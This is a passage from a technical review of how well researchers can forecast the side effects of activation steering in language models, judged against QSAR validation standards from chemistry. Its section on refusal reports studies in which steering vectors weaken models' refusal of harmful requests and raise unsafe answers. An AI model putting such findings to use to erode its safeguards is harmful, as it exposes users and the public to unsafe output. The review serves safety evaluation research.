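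Similarity sometimes predicts side effects correctly. In *PERSONA* (2026), nervousness and carelessness were positively correlated, and steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless. The side effect was 18% as large as the intended one. One pair of traits is not enough to tell how often such predictions are right.

### Forecasting with a probe and a map

Ong and colleagues replace the second steering vector with a probe, and add a model of what happens between the steered layer and a later one. The procedure has four steps:

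1. Generate 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model and have the judge score them on all 67 behaviours. Record the activations at the steered layer and at a readout layer four or five layers later.
2. For each observed behaviour j, fit a linear probe that predicts the judge's score from the readout-layer activation. Its weights form the direction rⱼ.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the readout-layer activation from the steered-layer activation. This is the propagation map.
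4. For steering vector vᵢ, compute the forecast M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩, the dot product of the propagated vector and the probe.

A positive forecast means that steering should raise the observed behaviour. In the example above, W leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose instead that the layers in between double the first entry and halve the second. Then v_B arrives at the readout layer as (1.2, 0.4), and its predicted effect on A changes from −0.2 to 1.2 − 0.4 = +0.8.

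W approximates the Jacobian between the two layers in the first-order argument, and rⱼ approximates the gradient of the behaviour's score. But both are estimated from natural variation in unsteered text, so they may reflect correlations that disappear when a researcher intervenes.

The forecasts also depend on some steering data. The researchers fitted both the probes and W with ridge regression, and chose the penalty for W by how well the forecasts matched the measured side effects of other behaviours, never using the effects of the behaviour being forecast. With a fixed penalty, the average rank correlation for new steering vectors falls from 0.354 to 0.269 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.393 to 0.326 in Gemma-3-12B, and stays at 0.352 in Qwen. The researchers added this tuning after an untuned map had performed worse than a simpler method on Gemma-3-12B.

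### Accuracy of the forecasts

In one test, the researchers left out a steered behaviour and forecast how steering it would affect the observed behaviours. In the other, they left out an observed behaviour and forecast how each steering vector would affect it. They included only observed behaviours that the probes could detect well in at least five of the six contexts, which left 42 in Gemma-3-4B, 37 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 in Qwen.

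The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. Each cell lists the values for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, in that order. The direct probe predicts effects from ⟨vᵢ, rⱼ⟩ without the map. The next three methods require steering results, so they serve as references. The last row gives the estimated highest correlation possible given measurement noise.

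| Method | Requires | New steered behaviour | New observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Steering vectors | 0.145 / 0.135 / 0.282 | 0.197 / 0.143 / 0.229 |
| Whitened cosine | Vectors and unsteered activations | 0.244 / 0.274 / 0.248 | 0.275 / 0.320 / 0.208 |
| Direct probe | Unsteered text | 0.288 / 0.338 / 0.248 | 0.223 / 0.290 / 0.240 |
| Propagation map | Unsteered text, plus tuning | 0.354 / 0.393 / 0.352 | 0.269 / 0.341 / 0.365 |
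| Average effect on each observed behaviour | Measured side effects | 0.262 / 0.191 / 0.150 | 0.149 / 0.262 / 0.134 |
| Actual activation shift, read by the probes | Steering with the vector | 0.327 / 0.447 / 0.343 | 0.271 / 0.365 / 0.349 |
| Nearest neighbour | Measured side effects | 0.466 / 0.518 / 0.523 | 0.323 / 0.395 / 0.516 |
| Measurement reliability | Repeated measurement | 0.827 / 0.890 / 0.907 | 0.794 / 0.865 / 0.888 |

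The propagation map beat raw cosine in all six comparisons, five of them significantly. It beat whitened cosine in four and roughly tied with it in the other two, both on new observed behaviours in the Gemma models. Its correlations are modest, between 0.27 and 0.39, while the highest possible with these measurements is about 0.8 to 0.9.

The nearest-neighbour method worked better. It forecasts a new vector's side effects by copying those of the most similar vector already tested, with similarity measured by the cosine between steering vectors. Vectors with a high cosine tend to have similar effects on other behaviours, much as QSAR assumes that similar molecules have similar activity, but a high cosine does not mean that one vector raises the other's behaviour. A team that has already measured side effects for 50 vectors could start from the nearest neighbour and add the map's forecast.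 This combination did better than the neighbour alone in all six comparisons.

The probes are the main weakness of the forecast. When the researchers gave them the actual activation change from steering the model, instead of the map's prediction, the correlations rose clearly only for new vectors in Gemma-3-12B. Replacing the probes with readout directions fitted to the measured side effects of other vectors helped much more, raising the correlation for new vectors to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activation change therefore contains much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

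Restricting the test to behaviours with good probes also improves the results. With all 67 observed behaviours included, the map's correlations fall to between 0.16 and 0.30. For new vectors in Gemma-3-4B, the map then does worse than using the average effect on each observed behaviour (0.221 against 0.257).

### Signs are easier to forecast than sizes

Ong and colleagues also checked whether the map predicted the correct sign for the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest. It was right for 68% of them in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

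That baseline is weak. Raw cosine got the sign right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the effects in its own top tenth, and a matched comparison found no significant difference between the methods. The evidence that the map improves on cosine therefore comes from how it ranks whole sets of side effects, not from the signs of the effects it flags. The map has a practical advantage, because it needs only a probe for the observed behaviour and can cover behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

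Flagging the tenth of effects that the map predicts will be largest would also miss most of the effects that are actually largest. The flagged tenth contained only 18% to 23% of them, compared with 10% for random selection. For the large effects it did find, the map predicted the sign correctly 90% to 97% of the time.

The size of a side effect depends more on the behaviour than on the steering vector. The behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, and the vector explained 5% to 15%. The researchers also used each method to predict which five behaviours a new vector would change most. Picking those with the largest average change under other vectors correctly identified 42% to 54% of them, compared with 25% to 34% for the map. A sensible audit would therefore check the most sensitive behaviours first and use the map to anticipate the direction of change. However, finding the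 sensitive behaviours requires steering with other vectors.

The map can help compare the total disturbance that different vectors cause, although none of these methods gives a calibrated forecast such as "refusal will fall by 0.4 points". The rank correlation between the length of Wv and a vector's average side effect was 0.51 in Gemma-3-4B, 0.79 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.65 in Qwen. The researchers had used lower strengths for the more disruptive vectors, which complicates the comparison. After they controlled for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer significant.

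*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also predicts overall damage from how far steering is expected to shift activations along directions other than the intended one. In Qwen2.5-14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. Stronger steering could both raise the measure and lower accuracy, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the measure predicts which vectors do more damage at the same strength.

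### The dispute over refusal

Developers worry most about side effects on safety. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering for harmless purposes, such as a particular output format, can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects across nine areas of safety and found that they depended on the combination of steering method, model and intended behaviour. Steering against hallucination, for example, moved one model's political views to the left and another's to the right. Developers therefore can't assume that a method of making steering vectors that was safe in one model will be safe in another.

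The cosine similarity between a steering vector and a refusal direction could be a simple warning sign that steering will make a model's answers less safe. The refusal direction is usually the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report that this worked well in tests of six models with three kinds of prompt. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the correlation between this cosine and the change in unsafe answers was between −0.78 and −0.99, so vectors that pointed away from refusal tended to produce more unsafe answers. The exception was the smallest model with one kind of prompt, where the correlation was 0.15.

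Ong and colleagues found that a steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction did not usefully predict its measured effect on refusal. A useful predictor would have given a clearly positive correlation, but the correlations were −0.22 in Gemma-3-4B, −0.13 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Qwen. The upper limits of the 95% intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, respectively.

The choice of model can't fully explain the conflict, because both groups tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Chance can't easily explain it either. Li and colleagues used only nine vectors per model, but a correlation of −0.93 from nine independent cases has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.99 to −0.70.

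A more likely reason is that the two studies measured different endpoints. Li and colleagues counted unsafe answers to clearly harmful requests. Ong and colleagues used a judge's rating of how strictly the model declined or qualified its answers, averaged over six contexts. Only one context consisted of borderline-harmful requests, so averaging could have diluted a relation specific to harmful requests. The refusal directions may also have differed in quality, because Li and colleagues selected theirs from several candidates by testing how well each controlled refusal. Scoring one set of vectors on both endpoints would show whether the endpoint explains the disagreement.

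Even if the correlation is real, the overlap may not be the main cause of the safety problem. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in unsafe answers shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, also found that this correction usually helped only modestly. They then used optimisation to find the component of each vector that harmed safety, and removing it brought unsafe answers close to or below the unsteered level while largely keeping the intended effect. This component need not match the known refusal direction, so the cosine may only be correlated with the cause.

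Models also seem to have more than one direction that controls refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding geometrically different refusal directions had broadly similar effects on how often models refused. A steering vector could therefore be perpendicular to the refusal direction that a developer checks and still overlap with another that controls refusal. It could also affect the checked direction indirectly, since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one of two perpendicular refusal directions can change how strongly the other appears in later layers.

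## Do the reported correlations amount to prediction?

The correlations reported for steering range from about zero to above 0.9, and few of the strong ones look like chance results. But they describe behaviours or features that researchers have already steered, and a forecast has to be about one that nobody has steered yet. Chemists took decades to learn how much correlation and forecasting accuracy can differ. By their standards, Ong and colleagues and Duan come closest to testing real forecasts, because they scored their predictors on whole behaviours or features left out of the fitting. Most of the other studies establish associations that someone could use to build a forecast.

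### How chance produces a good fit

In *Chance Correlations in Structure-Activity Studies Using Multiple Regression Analysis* (1972), Topliss and Costello replaced real data with random numbers and let a regression procedure pick the descriptors that fitted best. Many of the resulting equations fitted well, even though the data contained no real relationship. The fit improved when the procedure had more descriptors to choose from, including those that never entered the final equation. Readers therefore need to know how many descriptors were tried to judge the fit, and a paper that reports only the final equation omits that number.

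Random descriptors improve the fit even when nobody selects the best ones. With p random descriptors and n molecules, the expected R² is p/(n − 1), which is 0.36 for five descriptors and 15 molecules. Chemists often trace their rule of having at least five molecules per descriptor to this work.

The same arithmetic applies to steering. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless, independent descriptors at the 5% level. The chance that none is significant is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. With 24 concepts, a correlation reaches the 5% level at

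r = t / √(t² + n − 2) = 2.074 / √(2.074² + 22) ≈ 0.40

where 2.074 is the critical value of the t distribution for 24 cases. In half of such searches, the best of the 20 useless descriptors will have a correlation above about 0.43. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, a standard correction, raises the threshold to about 0.59.

Billa's correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* easily exceed this threshold. Most steering studies also tried only a few descriptors. Khan and colleagues tried three, two of them geometric. Across their eight combinations of layer and SAE in Gemma and Llama, 13 of the 16 correlations for the geometric descriptors were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would give about one. So screening too many descriptors is not the main weakness of this literature.

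Other choices, such as which concepts to include, can also act as a hidden search. Billa's first, more mixed set of concepts gave a rank correlation of only 0.18 (p = 0.54), and the high correlations came from the more uniform families written afterwards. The redesign was reasonable because differences in format can hide a real relation, but only a test on concepts someone else chose would show how much the result depends on the redesign.

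### Cross-validation and external validation

Chemists' usual defence against overfitting was cross-validation. In the leave-one-out version, they fit the model without molecule i, predict its activity, and repeat this for every molecule:

q² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the measured activity, ŷ₍ᵢ₎ is the prediction from the model fitted without molecule i, and ȳ is the average activity. A q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average. Many chemists took a q² above 0.5 as proof that a model could predict.

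In *Beware of q²!* (2002), Golbraikh and Tropsha tested whether q², a score from leave-one-out cross-validation, indicates how well a model predicts new molecules. For several sets of molecules, they compared each model's q² with its accuracy on a separate test set and found no correlation in any of the sets. They concluded that a high q² is necessary but not sufficient for accurate prediction. One reason is that when a single molecule is left out, its close relatives remain in the training data. Another is that if the modeller chose the descriptors using all the molecules, the omitted one has already influenced the model.

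The remedy is external validation on molecules that played no part in building or choosing the model:

R²_ext = 1 − Σ_test (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² / Σ_test (yⱼ − ȳ_train)²

The sums run over the test molecules, and ȳ_train is the average of the training set. Golbraikh and Tropsha's criteria include a q² above 0.5, a squared correlation above 0.6 on the test set, and a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 for a line through the origin relating predicted and measured values.

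The slope matters because a correlation is unaffected by errors in the forecasts' overall level or scale. For example, three new behaviours might have measured steering slopes of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, with forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 and a training average of 0.6. The squared errors sum to 0.26 and the squared distances from the training average to 0.84, so R²_ext is 1 − 0.26/0.84 = 0.69. If every forecast were 1.0 higher, the correlation with the measurements would still be 0.99, but R²_ext would fall to −2.4.

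Billa does not report a q², but the published values for the 24 families in Gemma-2-2B are enough to calculate one. A straight line that predicts the steering effect from peak lens accuracy has an R² of 0.61. Predicting each family from a line fitted to the other 23 gives a q² of 0.47, just below the chemists' threshold. The typical error is 0.044, about as large as the average effect of 0.047. The result also depends heavily on the gender family, for which the paper gives two different effects, 0.151 and 0.012. Using the lower one reduces q² to 0.14. Lens accuracy may still rank concepts usefully, but these data don't support using it to predict how large an effect will be.

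### Scrambling the outcomes

Another test from QSAR is to shuffle the activities among the molecules and repeat the whole modelling procedure, including the choice of descriptors. Doing this many times shows what scores the procedure reaches by chance. If the real model scores no better than most of the shuffled ones, its fit is not evidence that the descriptors predict activity.

Ong and colleagues fitted readout directions to measured side effects and got rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, which fell to 0.16 to 0.23 when they shuffled the labels of the steered behaviours. Some correlation remained because some observed behaviours change in similar ways under most vectors, and shuffling these labels preserves that tendency. The part of the score that depends on knowing which behaviour was steered is therefore smaller than the full 0.65 to 0.70, though still large.

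A predictor can do significantly better than shuffled labels and still fail on held-out data. In a smaller control experiment, Ong and colleagues fitted side effects to whitened cosine similarity. The permutation test gave p-values from 0.015 to below 0.005, and the fit explained up to 3.9% of the variance in the data used for fitting. But its held-out R² was between −0.005 and −0.002, which is slightly worse than guessing the average.

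Shuffling can also remove structure that a fair test should keep. To test whether lens accuracy tracks steering across layers, Billa shuffled the steering effects among the layers of each family, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched the observed correlation. But both quantities change fairly smoothly with depth, and shuffling removes that smoothness, so almost any two curves that rise towards the last layers would pass this test. A stricter test would pair the lens accuracy of one family with the steering effects of another. If the mismatched pairs correlated almost as well, lens accuracy would mostly reflect a depth pattern that all concepts share.

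### Correlation taken for mechanism

*The Trouble with QSAR* (Johnson, 2008) argues that chemists too often treat a correlated descriptor as the cause of activity. Its best-known illustration plots deaths on American roads against imports of fresh lemons from Mexico over five years, with an R² of 0.97. Any two quantities with a steady trend will correlate, so such a result can occur without random numbers or a long list of descriptors. Scrambling the years would not reliably expose the problem. Lemon imports might even predict road deaths until the trends diverged, but changing the imports would not reduce the deaths.

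Steering is an intervention of this kind, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* measures how badly observational coefficients can mislead about its effects. For each task, the study used one set of prompts to pick the ten active SAE features with the largest regression coefficients, then re-estimated the coefficients on other prompts and steered each feature slightly in both directions. In four models, the median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the median steering effect. The coefficient had the wrong sign for 50%, 43%, 21% and 40% of the task-feature pairs, so in the first model it predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance. These coefficients were estimated on prompts that were not used to pick the features, so held-out data alone cannot fix the problem, and a predictor of steering has to be tested against measured steering effects.

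All the main studies test against steered outcomes, so they avoid the crudest form of Johnson's fallacy. They could still commit a subtler form if a descriptor predicts steering only because it correlates with something else that varies across cases, such as vector length or depth. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that an unknown third variable could produce both the separation and the steerability they measured.

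### Splits that make prediction easy

How researchers choose test cases matters as much as having them. In *Time-Split Cross-Validation as a Method for Estimating the Goodness of Prospective Prediction* (2013), Robert Sheridan of the drug company Merck compared ways of dividing molecules into training and test sets. Random splits gave an R² that was too high, because chemists make molecules in series and members of the same series ended up in both sets. Leaving out whole classes of molecules gave an R² that was too low. Training on earlier molecules and testing on later ones gave an R² closer to that of true prospective prediction.

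*Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization* (Wallach and Heifets, 2018) measured whether active and inactive test molecules in public benchmarks lay closer to training molecules with the same label than to those with the opposite label. When they do, a model can score well by copying the label of the nearest training molecule. In seven widely used benchmarks, predictive methods' scores rose strongly with this redundancy, so much of the reported performance may have come from overfitting to the benchmarks.

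A similar bias can arise in steering. Ong and colleagues considered testing whether each method could identify behaviours that a vector would significantly change. By their loose criterion, a typical vector changed 28 to 35 of the 66 other behaviours, so random guesses would be right 42% to 53% of the time. Methods with access to earlier measurements were right for 82% to 92% of their top two predictions by picking behaviours that almost every vector changes. Ong and colleagues rejected this test and scored the whole ranking of side effects instead.

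Random splits of SAE features could also be too easy because SAEs often learn near-copies of one concept, which may land on both sides of a split. This is more likely in Khan and colleagues' experiments, which selected the features most specific to safety-related prompts, than in Duan's, which sampled 300 features without regard to topic. Neither study appears to have grouped similar features before splitting them. Khan's held-out R² values were near zero anyway, so any leakage can't have helped the regression much.

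### What the steering studies held out

To show that a predictor can tell whether a new behaviour will be steerable, a study must test it on held-out behaviours, meaning behaviours whose steering results were not used to build the predictor. Held-out questions about a behaviour whose vector and descriptor the researcher has already computed, even thousands of them, test only whether the vector works beyond the questions that produced it.

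The table compares the main studies. The second column counts behaviours, concepts or features once, however many layers or questions each study used.

| Study | Independent units | Held out | Descriptors tried | Steered outcomes used in fitting or selection | Main controls | Quality of the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 36 datasets, one model | Questions | Two main ones, plus variants | No predictor fitted | Other separating directions, seven prompt types | Average over 500 questions; many individual answers move the wrong way |
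| Bhattarai and Alhanai | 38 datasets, six models | Half of each dataset's questions | Four | No predictor fitted; best of four identified from results | Average effects of layer and dataset | Slope of multiple-choice logits |
| Billa | 23 or 24 concepts, five models | No concepts; thresholds checked on two further models | Three, plus output alignment | Yes, to set thresholds | Depth, shuffled layers | Probability of one word |
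| Khan and colleagues | 75 to 300 features per condition, one behaviour | Features, for R² | Three | Yes, to filter features and fit the regression | Shuffled descriptors | Detector found 57.5% of refusals |
| Duan | 300 features in each of four models | Features and text passages | Four families, in seven sets | Yes, to fit the regression | Firing frequency, activation size, effect size | Changes in logits and later features |
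| Ong and colleagues | 47 to 52 steered and 67 observed behaviours, three models | Whole behaviours | Several versions of cosine, a direct probe and a map | Yes, to tune the map | Shuffles, answer length, random directions | Split-half rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86 |

The studies in the first two rows do not fit a predictor, which is partly a strength. Only the choice of descriptor could be overfitted, so a correlation across behaviours is a fairly unbiased estimate of how well the descriptor would rank similar behaviours. But the studies provide no tested rule for converting a signal-to-noise ratio into a predicted slope.

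Billa held out less data, building each vector from two groups of prompts and then measuring its steering effect on one of those same groups. The recommended thresholds have better support because Billa set them using three models and checked them on two others, though with the same concepts.

Khan and colleagues' regression shows a sign of overfitting. In four of the five conditions with published results, the held-out R² rose when they removed maximum cosine from the three descriptors. At layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model, for example, it rose from 0.047 to 0.109. Maximum cosine correlates with steerability on its own, but it overlaps with neighbour density, and fewer than 100 features are too few to estimate their separate contributions well.

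### How reliable is the outcome itself?

A forecast cannot agree with an outcome better than the outcome agrees with itself. Ong and colleagues estimated this limit by computing each steered behaviour's side effects from two halves of the prompts. If r is the average correlation between the two halves, the highest correlation a perfect forecast could expect is

ρ_max = √(2r / (1 + r))

For new steered behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, r was 0.52, which gives 0.83. Finer details were less reproducible. When the researchers examined each of the six contexts separately and subtracted the average effect of each pair of behaviours, the remainder correlated at only 0.28 between the halves. Differences in a side effect between coding and creative writing would therefore be hard to predict, because little of the measured variation is stable.

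The refusal detector in Khan and colleagues' study became less accurate as steering grew stronger. It agreed with an independent judge on 78% of the checked answers overall. Agreement was only 60% at strength 10 and 50% at strength 20, as the text became largely repetitive. The checked answers included equal numbers of refusals and other answers at each strength, so 50% is no better than chance. Most features reached the refusal threshold at lower strengths, so the problem mainly affects the features that were hardest to steer.

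Averages over a dataset are more reliable than individual answers. In the earlier example of Tan and colleagues' measure, half the questions had a slope of 2.0 and half had −0.4. The slopes have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so an average over 500 questions has a standard error of only 0.05. A researcher can measure this average accurately and perhaps predict it well, but the prediction would have the wrong sign for half the questions.

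### Layers of one dataset are not separate evidence

Bhattarai and Alhanai count every combination of dataset and layer as one observation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so 38 datasets give 1,216 observations. But the activation at layer 14 is the activation at layer 13 plus the output of one layer, so the two layers tend to have similar steering vectors, separation and steering slopes. They are also measured on the same questions, including any that are ambiguously worded or wrongly labelled. If a dataset happens to have good separation and strong steering, it can add 32 points that all support the correlation.

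As a rough guide, N observations in groups of m contain about as much information about a correlation as

N / (1 + (m − 1) ρₓ ρᵧ)

independent ones, where ρₓ and ρᵧ are the correlations between layers of the same dataset for the descriptor and the outcome. If both were 0.7, the 1,216 observations would be worth about 75.

This mainly affects how certain the result is. The reported correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio in Llama 3.1 8B is 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.74, about what 500 independent observations would give. With 38 independent observations, the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.83. The relation would still be clear, but its strength would be much less certain, and small differences between descriptors would mean little.

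The problem is worse for the smaller groups of datasets. The correlations for the signal-to-noise ratio were 0.77 to 0.90 for safety and 0.69 to 0.86 for truthfulness, but these groups contain only seven and five datasets, respectively. With seven independent cases, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and with five it needs to exceed about 0.88. If the correlations across datasets at a single layer were as high as the pooled ones, the safety results would be narrowly significant, but none of the truthfulness results would be.

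Removing each layer's average effect, as Bhattarai and Alhanai did, prevents good layers from creating a correlation between behaviours, but a dataset that stands out at one layer will still tend to stand out at the next. It would be better to compute the correlation at one layer chosen in advance, or to estimate its interval by resampling whole datasets with all their layers. Ong and colleagues similarly resampled whole steered behaviours to get intervals for sign accuracy.

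The six models were all tested on the same 38 datasets, so they are not six independent samples of behaviours either. Separate studies also overlap, since Braun's 36 datasets and the 26 persona datasets of Bhattarai and Alhanai come from the same collection of questions written by language models. The agreement between these two studies shows that the relation holds in newer models, but gives less evidence that it holds for new behaviours.

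### The closest approaches to external validation

Ong and colleagues meet the most important condition, since they forecast the effects of steering each behaviour without using that behaviour's measured effects. Before running any forecast, they also fixed the criterion for which behaviours had good enough probes. They tested many versions of the rival method, cosine similarity, and picked the best for each model afterwards, but this gave an advantage to cosine similarity rather than to their own map.

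Their split still resembles a random split more than Sheridan's time split. The 67 behaviours include closely related ones, such as guiding a learner with hints and guiding a learner with questions, and when one is left out, the other stays in the training data. This should help the nearest-neighbour method most, because it copies the side effects of the most similar vector, and may partly explain why it did best. The map uses the other behaviours' steering results only to set one penalty, so it can copy less from them. Leaving out one group of behaviours at a time, such as all the tutoring ones or all the coding ones, would be a harder test for both methods.

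Duan came closer to how people would use a forecast by steering the features that his regression ranked highest and lowest. He had already steered these features once to measure their side effects, but he kept those measurements out of the regression. He also defined success in advance. A result was strong if the features predicted to be clean did better on both stability and collateral spread, partial if they did better on one, and weak otherwise. Of the nine combinations of model and descriptor set in his main results, one was strong, six were partial and two were weak. Eight of the 18 underlying tests were significant in the predicted direction, far more than would be expected by chance.

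In both studies, the same researchers chose the cases, built the predictor and measured the outcome. Independent replication is only partial. Bhattarai and Alhanai confirmed on newer models that the alignment descriptor studied by Braun and colleagues correlates with steerability, which makes it the best-replicated descriptor. Other ideas did less well when a second group tested them. Bas and Novak found no relation between their measure of separation and steering in free text. Ong's group could not confirm that similarity to a refusal direction predicts changes in refusal. The endpoints differed in both cases, though.

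No one seems to have publicly preregistered a steering forecast so far. Khan and colleagues call their ten-point refusal threshold "pre-registered", but they chose it partly from pilot runs, and it defines the outcome rather than predicting it. A real preregistration would be easy compared with one in chemistry. One group could publish predicted slopes for 50 behaviours written by another group, which would then steer the model.

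### What each score lets a user decide

A ranking that correlates with measured effects helps a user who can run only ten trials choose which candidates to try first, but it doesn't show whether any of them will work. Ong and colleagues' map, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 for new steered behaviours, put 58% to 62% of all pairs of side effects in the right order. For normally distributed data, a rank correlation of 0.7 would put about 75% of all pairs in the right order. The map was right for 70% to 73% of the quarter of pairs whose measured effects differed most, and no better than chance for the closest quarter.

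To choose a steering strength in advance, or to check whether a side effect will stay below some limit, a user needs a numerical prediction, so R² is the relevant score. Even a fairly good R² of 0.6 leaves large errors, reducing the typical error by only 37% compared with always guessing the average (1 − √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.37). The best version of cosine similarity that Ong and colleagues tested had a held-out R² of 0.23, a reduction of 12%. When R² is near zero, as in Khan and colleagues' regressions, the average strength is a better starting point than the descriptor's prediction.

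AUROC applies when the decision is between two groups, such as features that are easy or hard to steer. Its practical value depends on how common each group is. In the first of Khan's conditions, 62 of the 88 features that reached the refusal threshold needed a strength of 3 or less, so a random pick from the 88 would be easy to steer 70% of the time. The predictor's AUROC was 0.61. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, picking the top ten features would raise the share of easy ones to about 83%. That might avoid two or three failures in twenty attempts. The same AUROC would be more useful if easy features were rare and each failure wasted more work.

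Sign accuracy is how often a method correctly predicts whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Knowing the likely direction may be enough to decide whether to test for more refusals or fewer. Sign accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the more common sign, which is 90% if 90% of the effects are increases. It also doesn't measure size, so a method can have high sign accuracy on the effects it flags and still miss most of the large ones, as Ong and colleagues' map did.

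## How far beyond its own data can a predictor be trusted?

A held-out test shows how well a predictor works on cases that resemble its training data, but the next behaviour someone wants to steer may not resemble them. Chemists handle this problem by defining an applicability domain, the range of molecules for which they consider a model's predictions reliable. The main steering studies don't define one formally, but some publish enough data to work one out.

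### How chemists draw the boundary

The simplest method records the lowest and highest value of each descriptor among the training molecules and accepts a new molecule if all its values lie within those ranges. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, point out that this ignores correlations between descriptors. If all the heavy training molecules dissolve well in fat, the method can still accept a heavy molecule that dissolves well in water. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training molecule, can exclude that molecule. Neither method can detect gaps in the middle of the data.

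Leverage measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data, and it takes correlations into account:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is the table of training cases, with a column of ones for the constant and one column per descriptor, and x is the corresponding row for the new case. With p descriptors and n training cases, the average leverage of the training cases is (p + 1)/n. Chemists usually distrust a prediction when its leverage exceeds three times that average, 3(p + 1)/n. For three descriptors and 24 concepts, the limit is 3 × 4/24 = 0.5.

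This limit is a convention. If the fitted relation still holds at the new point, the standard deviation of the prediction error is σ√(1 + h), where σ is the scatter around the fit and h is the leverage. At a leverage of 0.5, this is only 22% larger than σ. Leverage therefore accounts for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, but not for the risk that a different relation applies outside the data.

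Other methods measure the distance from a new molecule to its nearest neighbours in the training set. *Deep Learning-driven research for drug discovery* uses a common threshold and sets it at the average distance between neighbouring training molecules plus half a standard deviation. Density methods place a small bell curve on each training molecule, add up the curves, and reject a new molecule where the total is low. Unlike ranges and hulls, they can detect gaps inside the data.

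Conformal prediction gives each forecast an interval instead of accepting or rejecting it. The modeller sets aside calibration cases and records the predictor's absolute error on each. With 19 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the 18th smallest error becomes the half-width of the interval, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that error is 0.3, a forecast of 0.8 becomes an interval from 0.5 to 1.1. These intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the predictor, as long as new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. Cases involving a new kind of concept violate this condition, and the basic method does not detect this.

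### Does error grow with distance?

Predictions are often less accurate for inputs far from the training data. Sahigara's group tested a model of how strongly chemicals accumulate in living organisms, fitted to 378 chemicals. Its predictive R² was 0.80 on 95 test chemicals from the same collection, but 0.62 on 108 chemicals from another source. Excluding the 13 that lay furthest from their five nearest training molecules raised the R² on the second set to 0.75. Checking whether each chemical's descriptors fell within the training ranges excluded only two of the 108. A density method raised the R² to 0.77 but excluded 46, nearly half the set.

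On the 95 more familiar chemicals, however, some boundaries excluded the wrong molecules. The convex hull excluded 22, and the model predicted these slightly better than those inside the hull. Sahigara and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every data set.

In *MetaTREE, a Novel Database Focused on Metabolic Trees*, accuracy fell as the distance to the nearest training molecule grew. *A Leakage-Aware Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models* found a similar trend for the density and surface tension of certain solvents, but an irregular one for their electrical conductivity, probably because the descriptors didn't capture the kind of similarity that matters for conductivity.

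Accuracy can also look unrelated to distance from the training data because the test covers too narrow a range of distances. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* divided 209 persistent industrial chemicals into quarters by their similarity to the training data. From the least to the most similar quarter, the AUROC was 0.737, 0.724, 0.730 and 0.759. But most of the 20,793 untested chemicals in the same library were less similar to the training data than any of the 209, so the flat trend is weak evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for them.

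### Activity cliffs

Distance from the training data is a poor guide to a prediction's reliability when two very similar molecules behave differently, a pair chemists call an activity cliff. Changing a single atom can alter binding strength by as much as a thousandfold, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* Gerald Maggiora argued in the editorial *On Outliers and Activity Cliffs* (2006) that cliffs help explain why QSAR models often disappoint.

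van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, measured the damage. They collected potency data on more than 35,000 molecules and 30 biological targets, such as the dopamine D3 receptor. They counted a pair as a cliff if the molecules were more than 90% similar on at least one of three measures and differed at least tenfold in potency. They then trained 720 models and compared the error on cliff molecules with the error on all test molecules.

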